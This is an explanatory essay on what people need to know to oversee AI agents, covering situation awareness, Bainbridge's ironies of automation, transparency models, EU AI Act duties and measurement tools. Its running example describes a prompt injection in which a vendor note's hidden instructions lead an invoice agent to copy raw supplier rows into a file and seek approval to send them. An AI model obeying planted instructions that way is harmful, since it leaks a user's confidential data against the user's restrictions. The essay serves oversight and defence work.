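# What people must understand about AI agents to oversee them and step in

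## Supervising an agent instead of doing the task

An AI agent is a software or robotic system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. Human oversight means that the people responsible for the result follow or check what an agent does, and correct, stop or replace it when it goes wrong. Some laws require such oversight, most prominently the European Union's AI Act, which requires it for high-risk systems. Decades before these laws, researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, were already studying how people supervise machines in cockpits and control rooms. Much of the current thinking about AI agents starts from their findings.

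Many of today's software agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes or needs something from a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds that the model is only one part of an agent. The tools, files and standing instructions around the model determine what it can access, so the risks of using the same model can differ greatly from one computer to another. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about overseeing agents. They counted a tool as an agent only if it planned and acted autonomously, which excluded tools that merely auto-complete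 code.

### The invoice example

An accountant asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Midway through the job, the agent reads a note from a vendor in which someone has hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The accountant sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, and clicks yes.

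The case comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which also tests how people judge such requests. Hossain and colleagues call it a cumulative authorization failure, in which the last step passes every check but the whole sequence does what the user had forbidden. The accountant would face the same problem without an attacker if the agent had simply attached the wrong file.

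If she had done the reconciliation by hand, she would have known where every figure in the report came from, because she would have put it there. A supervisor has to find out the state of the work some other way, since she doesn't learn it by doing the task.

Supervising an agent also differs from weighing a piece of advice. If the accountant had asked a program whether two invoices were duplicates, she could have checked its one answer by comparing them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), oversight of older AI systems mostly meant checking a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score. An agent takes many intermediate actions, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and any of them may contain the error. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the overseer is usually the user, who wanted to hand off the job in the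 first place.

A distracted person is fairly safe from bad advice, because it does nothing until someone follows it, but an agent with permission to proceed keeps going while its overseer looks away.

### From noticing to acting

It helps to split the overseer's job into five steps: noticing, understanding, predicting, deciding and acting. The steps need not happen in order, since people often decide where to look by guessing what will happen next, but a failure at any step can undermine the others.

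Noticing means registering that something relevant has happened, in this case that the agent wrote report.csv from the raw rows. An overseer who misses this has no reason to suspect anything, so the other four links never start. Comprehending means understanding why the event matters. The accountant may well read a log line about selected rows and take it for routine bookkeeping, without realizing that a file restricted to totals now contains raw rows.

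Projecting means working out what will happen if nobody intervenes. Here, the rows of data will leave the company, and nobody can get them back. An overseer who understands the present but does not look ahead loses time to intervene and learns of the harm only as it happens.

The overseer must then decide what to do, and can err in either direction. An accountant with a deadline may approve a file she has doubts about. An anxious one may refuse every attachment, which keeps the data safe but makes the agent useless. Either mistake wastes the understanding already gained. The last step, acting, includes anything the overseer does to change the agent's course, such as refusing, correcting, interrupting, or taking over, which means doing the task in the agent's place. Acting requires a control that works before the message goes out, and taking over also requires someone who can still produce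 the totals. Without these, a correct decision takes effect too late or leads to a second failure.

Separating the stages of oversight is useful because a fix for one may not help with the next. If an approval prompt shows only the pending action, the supervisor won't notice a problem when the evidence for it is several steps back. Adding the full log fixes this but makes comprehension the difficulty, because, as Hossain and colleagues observe, the supervisor must now work out which earlier steps bear on the current one.

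### Situation awareness and the mental model

The first three links correspond to situation awareness, the most widely used concept in this literature. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined it in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research for military settings, uses her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, level 2 is comprehending their meaning, and level 3 is projecting their status in the near future. The National Academies cite a later analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, including some in military aviation, where situation awareness predicted performance. A count of positive findings doesn't show how strong the relationship is, but it does suggest that situation awareness matters for performance.

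People often confuse situation awareness with a mental model, which is a person's lasting, partial picture of how an agent works, what it can do and where it fails. A mental model changes slowly, while situation awareness concerns the present moment and needs constant updating. For example, the accountant may know that the agent sometimes obeys instructions it finds in documents, which is part of her mental model, and also notice that it has just opened a vendor note with instructions in it, which is part of her situation awareness.

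An overseer can have a good mental model of agents without being aware of what a particular agent is doing, or the reverse. A new employee who has never heard that a document can steer an agent may follow every step on the screen and see nothing odd in the vendor note. A veteran who knows this weakness well may have been in a meeting when the agent opened the note. Training would help the new employee, and a better display would help the veteran. Still, the mental model and awareness depend on each other. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, writes that the mental model directs attention to relevant information and lets people combine what they perceive to understand the situation and project what will happen next. An overseer with a poor model will tend to look in the wrong places, even when paying close attention.

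### Before, during and after

Supervising an agent is usually called having a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers several kinds of oversight. The person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or inspect the finished product. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, therefore warns that the phrase does not name "a binary safeguard". Three arrangements are common in practice, and they differ in what the overseer can see and what they can still change.

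*Approval before an action* gives a person the most power, because the agent waits until the person allows the action. But the person often has little evidence to judge by, as the invoice case shows. Approving every action also quickly becomes tedious, so many systems ask only when a risk signal appears. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. A person can also approve the whole plan at the outset, as Anthropic's Plan Mode allows. This applies their judgement to the overall strategy, where it probably matters most. It would not have helped the accountant, because the plan to reconcile, total and send was good and the problem arose later.

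In *live monitoring*, a person watches the agent run and can interrupt it. The accountant could have caught the copying as it happened if she had been watching and had remembered the restriction. Interrupting also becomes less useful as agents get faster. When operations are too fast to follow, the National Academies do not expect a person "on the loop" to step in before an error occurs, only to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. This limits how often an error repeats but doesn't prevent the first one.

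*Review afterwards* gives the fullest view, because the reviewer has the complete trace (the record of the agent's plan, reasoning and actions) and time to study it. But it protects against mistakes only if the result can still be reversed. A developer who reads an agent's code before merging it into the product can reject it, but the accountant who opens the trace on Friday can't take back rows the auditor has had since Tuesday. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, also expresses doubt that rollbacks and emergency kill switches will always be effective against agents.

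People mix these arrangements and also do a fair amount of work beforehand. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed configured their agents before the first prompt, planned with them, monitored them, and reviewed their work.

Oversight is shifting away from approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them, and recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were already moving that way. In early 2026 usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.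 The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that on most individual and team plans, an automated classifier would check each action in place of the user. One reason was that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic grants. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approval has become a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings or company policy indicate.

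### Bainbridge's ironies

All three arrangements assume that the person will be able to do the job when called on. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reasons for doubting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which nobody may have planned any support. The operator must also monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

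Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and will then struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process develops only through practice with feedback, and it becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Those on manual control would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. But operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have less time.

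Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for operators to check that a system is working properly when it was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and that judgement has no firm basis if the computer was brought in because human judgement was inadequate.

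The loss of manual dexterity hardly matters for an accountant supervising a software agent. Time pressure is also often milder. Bainbridge allowed that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should just shut down, and a request to send a file, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait an hour. The accountant also doesn't have to match the agent at arithmetic to see that raw rows should stay in the company.

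The argument about knowledge holds up much better. An accountant who has not reconciled invoices for two years will be slower to spot errors in a reconciliation, and clicking through approval requests does not give her practice at reconciling. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony already applies to AI agents. Theirs is a position paper and the evidence on agents specifically is still early, but they can point to developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who had grown distant from the code they had to review.

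Claude Code's auto mode closely matches Bainbridge's division of labour. A classifier handles routine actions, and if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The person must then decide the cases the automation could not settle, possibly after hours of not watching the agent.

### The out-of-the-loop problem and the automation conundrum

People who supervise automation are worse at detecting its failures and at taking over than people who were doing the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley traces it to a loss of situation awareness caused by poor information displays, by complacency and lapses of vigilance, and by a loss of mental engagement as the person stops working on the problem and starts receiving information about it. Better displays alone are unlikely to be enough,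 because they address only the first of these causes.

Endsley cites a review of major airlines' accidents from 1972 to 2013. In 26 of them, all related to automation, the pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automated systems were doing and working with them correctly. These accidents show that the problem can kill people, but not how common it is or how many accidents the same automation prevented.

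*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". It arises because checking seems less worthwhile as the system proves reliable. An accountant checks an agent's second report with some care, but after forty-nine good reports, checking the fiftieth seems like a waste of time, since it is probably correct too.

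Endsley uses "more automation" to mean higher levels of automation, as well as automation used for more functions, for longer periods and over longer sequences of tasks. AI agents are growing in these ways at once. According to The Decoder's account of the Claude Code data, the median work step lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

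Some of what Endsley wrote in 2023 about the limits of AI, with that year's ChatGPT in mind, is now out of date. The conundrum still holds because it never depended on the machine being weak, and if anything it should become more severe as agents improve. However, it describes how ready the overseer is, which doesn't directly determine total harm. A very reliable agent with an inattentive supervisor may still do less harm than a poor one under constant watch, depending on how often the agent fails and how much harm a missed failure does.

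## What the overseer has to know

Endsley's conundrum explains why overseers tend to know too little, but not what they ought to know. They can't be expected to know everything, since an accountant who checked every line of an agent's work might as well reconcile the invoices herself. Researchers have been listing what overseers need to know for more than twenty years, mostly for robots and military systems. The lists overlap a good deal, but each covers something the others miss.

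### Goals, reasons and forecasts

In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Their later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes three levels of information that an agent should give the person it works with. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its forecasts of the likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain those forecasts are.

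The SAT levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what should be on the screen rather than what is in a person's head. Someone can read a complete screen and still not understand it. The SAT levels are also independent of one another, so a designer can leave one out. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, notes that Chen and colleagues thought the proposed action and its projected outcome might be enough when time is short. The overseer would then decide without seeing the agent's reasoning.

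*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) groups similar information into four "models" that a robot should convey to its user. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad principles it acts on, including whether it would ever override an order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, errors and capabilities under present conditions. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers the information it has about the terrain, weather, possible threats and time available.

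Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an overseer who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if the robot should be on its way back to base, something is probably wrong. The overseer has to know the robot's goal to interpret its behaviour.

The intentional model is the main part of Lyons's account that SAT lacks. A screen that shows the current goal won't show the accountant what the agent's developers designed it for or which instructions it will refuse. This information changes little during a job, so a live display is a poor place for it. Lyons suggests conveying it through training.

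### The human's part in the work

The lists so far cover only the agent. Lyons adds two models for what the system has registered about the person, which he calls "robot-of-human" transparency. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue, so a robot might offer to take on more when its user is overloaded. The overseer needs to know about these judgements because they affect what the system does. If an agent sends the accountant fewer warnings because it has classed her as busy, she should know that she can no longer take a lack of warnings to mean that all is well.

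In the 2018 version of SAT, transparency is two-way, so the human also shares goals, reasoning and forecasts with the agent. Chen and colleagues considered adding a chat box to one of their simulations to allow this, but expected that it would require either extensive user training or an agent that understood natural language well. Agents built on language models have removed that obstacle, and people now usually instruct them by typing messages.

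Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* divides the situation awareness that people and AI systems need to share into three kinds. Taskwork awareness concerns the job and its surroundings. Agent awareness concerns what the agent is doing, how well it is doing it and what it will do next. Teamwork awareness concerns who is doing what and how the parts fit together. Listing the task separately is useful because the accountant could know everything about the agent and still not know that the auditor may receive only totals.

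The National Academies point out that information doesn't help a team if the person who needs it doesn't have it, even if other members do. If the finance director wrote the totals-only rule into the agent's instructions, the accountant who answers the approval request may never have seen it. The National Academies also include people's awareness of their own condition, such as whether they are too tired, too busy or too poorly trained for the task. Displays rarely show this, but it matters if, for example, the accountant hasn't reconciled an invoice in two years.

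### Seeing, predicting and directing

*Coactive Design* (Johnson and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing teamwork between people and robots. It derives three requirements from how each side depends on the other. Observability means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment, and that the other can interpret them. Predictability means that each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a well-timed warning.

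An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), covers only observability and directability, and treats knowing what the automation will do next as part of observability. It seems right to treat prediction separately for AI agents, because an overseer can read a complete log of what an agent has done and still have little idea what it will do next.

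Directability is a property of the system, but to use it, the overseer has to know which controls exist and what they do. The original SAT levels cover what the agent is doing, why, and with what result, but not what the overseer could do about it.

Johnson and colleagues also give the clearest answer to how much to show. They aim for sufficient information, not the maximum, because too much can be as big a problem as too little. What is sufficient depends on who relies on whom for what. In the invoice case, the accountant relies on the agent for the arithmetic, while the company relies on her to keep supplier data from leaving, so she needs a clear view of outgoing files much more than she needs to see every addition. Johnson and colleagues also recommend supporting dependencies that are merely helpful, such as one teammate telling another that it has started to rain. Similarly, if the agent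 had reported finding instructions in a vendor's note, the accountant would have been warned several steps before the approval request.

### Using an agent, knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

The lists mix three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. Functional knowledge is knowing how to use the agent: how to set a restriction, how to open a file before it is sent, what clicking "allow" permits and how to stop the run. Structural knowledge is knowing how the agent works. For example, a language model receives the user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in a vendor's note can act as a command. Knowledge of failures is knowing where the agent goes wrong, how often and under what conditions.

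Most users, like most drivers, get by on functional knowledge, which is enough while things go well. Structural knowledge helps in situations that nobody has described in advance. Someone who understands that the agent reads everything as a single stream of text can work out that emails, web pages and spreadsheet comments are all risky, even if they have only heard about the vendor's note. But they can't work out how often such a trick succeeds without test results or experience. A colleague who has watched the agent for a year may have a better idea, even if they know nothing about language models.

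Knowledge of how an agent works and knowledge of how it fails become outdated at different rates. *AI Transparency and Explainability*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2022 review, predicts that people will find it increasingly hard to keep an accurate mental model of AI systems that learn and change. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the new one still reads documents and instructions as one stream, but it may be much better at resisting planted instructions, or it may fail at something the old one handled well. Knowledge of failures is probably the most valuable kind for an overseer, and it also needs updating most often.

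### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts capacities and limits first. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and duly monitor its operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rest of the clause, under which monitoring includes detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. The Commission's 2021 draft required overseers to "fully understand" the capacities and limitations, according to *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), a commentary on that draft. Nobody fully understands a large language model, including its developers, so no overseer of one could have met that standard. The final text sets an achievable standard, but somebody has to decide which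 limitations are relevant.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards could define "properly understand" more precisely, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agent that reconciles invoices would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

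The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page does not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the European Commission limit how the article applies to AI in certain products where existing product law protects people at least as well. It also rewrites the duty on AI literacy so that companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

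Article 14 likewise obliges the provider to make understanding possible, which does not ensure that anyone understands. Under Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that overseers can do this only if they have the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions, suitable intentions and "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation they must decide in. This includes knowing what the system is doing, the risks and benefits, the available interventions and the effects each would have. Overseers may also need social or cultural knowledge to recognise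 some risks. They can be ignorant of much else, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

Sterz and colleagues link this to blame, since they hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, if the accountant had no way of learning what was in report.csv, she was not an effective overseer and is not fully responsible for the leak. The conditions may also affect each other. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. This result concerns how knowledgeable people felt, which can differ from how much they knew.

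### The invoice example, item by item

The table below applies these kinds of knowledge to the accountant, at the moment when the agent asks to send report.csv.

| Kind of knowledge | The question it answers | The mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its rules | What may the auditor receive? | Approving the file because the auditor is an approved recipient |
| The agent's state and recent actions | What is in report.csv, and which step put it there? | Judging the file by its ordinary name |
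| The agent's reasons | Why did it copy the raw rows, and on whose instructions? | Refusing the file but leaving the vendor's note where the agent will read it again |
| The projected outcome | What happens if I click yes? | Treating the email as something she can undo later |
| Uncertainty | Which entries did the agent guess at? | Passing on a doubtful total as a settled one |
| The division of work | Whose job is it to check that only totals go out? | Assuming that the agent has already checked |
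| Functional knowledge | How do I open the file, or refuse this one action? | Abandoning the whole job, or approving because refusing looks complicated |
| Structural knowledge | How can a document change what the agent does? | Treating a vendor's note as harmless data |
| Knowledge of failures | When does this agent tend to go wrong? | Giving a run that read outside documents the same quick glance as one that didn't |
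| Her own condition | Am I fit to judge this now? | Deciding at the end of a long day when the request could wait |

She didn't need every row to prevent the leak. Knowing the rule about totals and the contents of the file would have been enough, though neither would have been enough alone.

### Where the lists agree and what they leave vague

The National Academies compared lists of what people need to know about an AI system and found general agreement that they need to know its goals, plans and progress. Most lists also included what the system is doing at the moment, and nearly all covered what will happen next in some form.

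Some of the categories don't have clear boundaries. In Bhaskara's account of SAT, the agent's past performance appears both as part of its reasoning and as part of its forecasts. SAT also places uncertainty with the forecasts, but the National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which it can arise at every stage. With the invoices, the data may be incomplete, the agent may have misread two invoices as duplicates, its forecast may be off, or the chosen action may not work. If the agent reports only "90% confident", the accountant can't tell which of these uncertainties the figure refers to.

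The level of detail is a more serious problem. None of the lists defines how large a "current action" or "goal" is. An agent might run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a display could describe each one or summarise them all as "reconciling invoices". In the accountant's case, that summary would have been accurate even while the agent was copying the raw rows. The lists are also vague about how much knowledge is enough. "Sufficient", "relevant" and "properly" all depend on the purpose, and an organisation may discover only after an accident that its overseers knew too little. The best solution is probably to start with the mistakes that would do the most harm and work out what an overseer would have to know to catch each one.

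SAT and much of Lyons's list also rely on the agent for information. This works for faults that the agent can detect, such as a weak sensor. But an agent that has followed a planted instruction may not detect that anything is wrong. It would report its goal as "send report to auditor", cite the instruction in its reasoning, and forecast a successful delivery. The National Academies call for particular attention to cases where a system cannot recognise its own limits. In those cases, the overseer needs knowledge that doesn't come from the agent, above all knowledge of the task and its rules.

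### Reasons, or only limits and effects

In these lists, "reasoning" means the considerations behind an action: the sources the agent used, the constraints it applied and the options it rejected. None of the lists requires an overseer to follow the computation inside a neural network. It is still debatable whether overseers need to know even the considerations.

The case against requiring overseers to know an agent's reasons is that harm lies in effects. Someone working beside a factory robot has to see that the arm is about to hit a colleague and know where the stop button is, and can learn the reason for the movement later. Likewise, "raw supplier rows, outside recipient" gives the accountant all she needs to refuse. She can confirm it by opening the file, whereas a reason can sound convincing and be wrong, and a language model may not describe its own reasons accurately. The National Academies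 cite studies in which explanations risked making people rely too much on automation, even when the explanations added nothing meaningful. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments on transparency and found that adding the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that further detail sometimes made it worse.

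The case for telling overseers an agent's reasons is strongest when they know something the agent doesn't. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent whose plan respects three constraints. Its overseer has an intelligence report showing that one of the constraints doesn't matter, but the plan looks fine, so the overseer can tell that a better one is available only by seeing the agent's reasoning. Lyons describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An overseer who knows that the robot relies on the sensors can take over navigation on hearing that someone has compromised them. A list of the agent's usual failures would not help in either case, because the agent is working as designed.

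How much the accountant needs to know depends on what she does after noticing the raw rows. She can refuse the file without knowing the agent's reasons. To correct the agent and let it finish, she has to find out why it included the rows, or it may reread the vendor's note and build the same file again. Overseers who only stop agents can manage by knowing the agent's limits and the effects of its actions, but those who must also get the work done need to know at least which sources and instructions the agent acted on.

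Article 14 is compatible with both positions. Its first requirement mentions only capacities and limitations, but others concern interpreting the system's output and deciding whether to disregard it. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* guidance treats explanations as a way to meet these other requirements. How explanations help also depends on timing. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* describes them as mainly retrospective, useful for building the mental model, and recommends displays of the present and near future for situation awareness. The National Academies likewise expect explanations to help mostly with later decisions when time is short, but allow that they can inform the current one when there is time to read them, as there is in the accountant's case.

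## How understanding is measured

Researchers can only infer from what the accountant says or does whether she knows what is in report.csv, and they have built many tools for this. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 tools for situation awareness alone. There is little evidence about how well most of them work.

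These tools measure what a person knows at a given moment, or how aware they feel. Other methods test the person's mental model of the agent, or count how many of its errors the person catches.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-supported tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a person works on a simulated task, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions about what is going on. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full state of the simulation.

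Suppose two accountants supervise a simulated version of the invoice job, and the experimenter freezes the simulation just after the agent writes report.csv. Each accountant then answers 12 questions, four for each level of situation awareness.

| Level | Example question | First accountant | Second accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which file did the agent write last? | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
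| 2. Comprehension | Does it contain anything the auditor may not see? | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 3. Projection | What will the agent ask permission to do next? | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Both accountants get 7 of 12 right, or 58%. The first saw everything on the screen without realising where it was leading, while the second missed some details but had a good idea of what was coming. This is why Moens and colleagues advise against adding up scores from different levels. If each question offers four possible answers, the first accountant's 25% on projection is no better than guessing. Four questions are too few to judge one person by, since a single lucky guess adds 25 points. Researchers therefore usually compare the averages of groups, such as people using two different displays.

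Moens and colleagues recommend three to five practice trials and at least two or three freezes per scenario. The freezes should come at random times, three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each should last no more than two minutes and include roughly 10 to 15 questions.

To find out how well SAGAT works, Endsley looked at studies where there was reason to expect a difference in awareness, for example between experts and novices, and counted how often SAGAT detected it. According to Moens and colleagues, it detected the difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as designed. These figures may be too high, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, or too low, because some of the expected differences may not have existed. Moens and colleagues also point out that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity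 comes from Endsley's own reviews, although these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

There is less evidence on reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, on a scale from about 0 to 1, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. In one study of nursing students, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, reports values of 0.64 and 0.76 from two studies and rates the quality of that evidence as very low. A low alpha is not necessarily a flaw here, because the questions deliberately cover different things, and an accountant can know the name of the file without knowing the rule about totals.

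According to Moens and colleagues, 11 studies tested the common worry that freezing the task harms performance or workload, and none found any harm. A more serious concern for research on oversight is that the questions can give people the knowledge they are meant to test. If the experimenter asks whether report.csv contains anything confidential, the accountant will probably open the file as soon as the simulation resumes, and the experimenter won't learn whether she would have thought to check it herself. Mixing that question in with a dozen others helps a little, but asking it only after she has approved or refused the file would be safer.

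### Asking while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The person learns that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready and answers it. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took. An accountant who takes three seconds to say which file contains the raw rows either knew the answer or knew exactly where to look, while one who takes 25 seconds probably had to search the log.

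An overseer with a good trace doesn't need to memorise it. She loses marks on SAGAT for forgetting something she could have looked up in a moment, whereas on SPAM she gets credit for finding it quickly. However, being able to find a fact is useful only if something prompts her to look for it, and in a SPAM test the experimenter's question prompts her.

SPAM seems to be the weaker instrument overall. It detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies, although its scores did predict performance. People can also put off a question until they are less busy, so their answers may be a poor measure of awareness in the busy moments when it is most likely to fail. In six of 15 studies, SPAM made performance worse or increased workload. Moens and colleagues still consider it an option where stopping the task is impossible, but this reason for using it applies less to software agents, which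 an experimenter can pause much more easily than an aircraft.

### Asking people how well they understand

It is much cheaper to ask people to rate their own awareness. The usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after the task. In its short form they rate three things, typically from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood what was happening. The score is

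SART = understanding − (demand − supply).

An accountant who rates her understanding at 6, the demand on her attention at 5 and her supply of attention at 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. Two of the three ratings concern attention and workload, so the score can change even when her understanding doesn't.

Satisfaction scales for explanations work similarly. After a system explains itself, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I understand how the system works" or "the explanation was detailed enough". Neither questionnaire has questions with right or wrong answers.

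People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to how well they do when tested. Most studies that used both SART, a self-rating, and a probing method such as SAGAT found no significant correlation between them, though some found a moderate one. SART may be measuring confidence. One experiment reviewed by Moens and colleagues used a method called QUASA, which tests people's knowledge of the situation and asks how confident they are in their answers. Participants with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. This is only one study, and the usual result is no relationship.

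An accountant who never noticed the agent copying raw rows doesn't feel that anything is missing, so she has no reason to give herself a low rating. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they knew little at the time, so when an agent usually gets things right, the overseer's self-ratings may largely reflect how good the agent is. Hase and Bansal's experiment suggests that satisfaction with an explanation has a similar weakness as a measure.

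Self-ratings are useful as long as researchers treat them as measures of confidence. An overseer who feels sure of her understanding is less likely to check the agent's work, and confidence can rise even among users who have missed an agent's errors.

### Watching instead of asking

An expert observer can rate someone's behavior, such as whether they check the right instruments and tell colleagues what they notice. Hospitals use many scales for this, often within broader ratings of teamwork and other skills. Observers tend to agree less about situation awareness than about those other skills, probably because they can't see it directly. Someone who works silently, such as an accountant reading a log, would give observers almost nothing to rate.

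Eye trackers show where a person looks and for how long, without interrupting them. They mostly provide evidence about level 1, since people can look straight at something without understanding it. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation. Eye movements also change with workload and emotion, which makes them harder to interpret.

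### Testing the mental model

All of these tools test what someone understands about the current situation. To test what they understand about the agent in general, researchers can describe a case, ask what the agent will do, and compare the answer with what it does. In a harder version, they change one fact and ask again. If the accountant expects the agent to follow an instruction in a vendor's note, researchers might ask whether it would also follow one in a spreadsheet comment, or whether it would still follow the note if it asked for a payment instead of a file. Someone who has only memorised what the agent did last time may pass the first test but fail the second.

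The choice of cases strongly affects the result. If an agent behaves properly in 90% of them, a person who always predicts proper behaviour gets 90% right without understanding anything about its failures. A good test therefore needs plenty of cases in which the agent goes wrong. Agents built on language models can also act differently when given the same task twice, so running each case many times and asking people how likely an outcome is works better than asking for a single yes-or-no prediction.

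Researchers can also ask people to set out their mental model explicitly. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists four common techniques: rating how closely each pair of concepts is related, arranging concepts or actions in a map, sorting cards into groups, and answering questions on a rating scale. Its meta-analysis of 23 studies found that teams whose members had similar mental models performed better, regardless of how researchers measured the models. But only the methods that captured how knowledge was organised predicted how well team members worked together during the task. A rating scale can show that the accountant knows about vendor notes and outgoing files, but not whether she connects the two.

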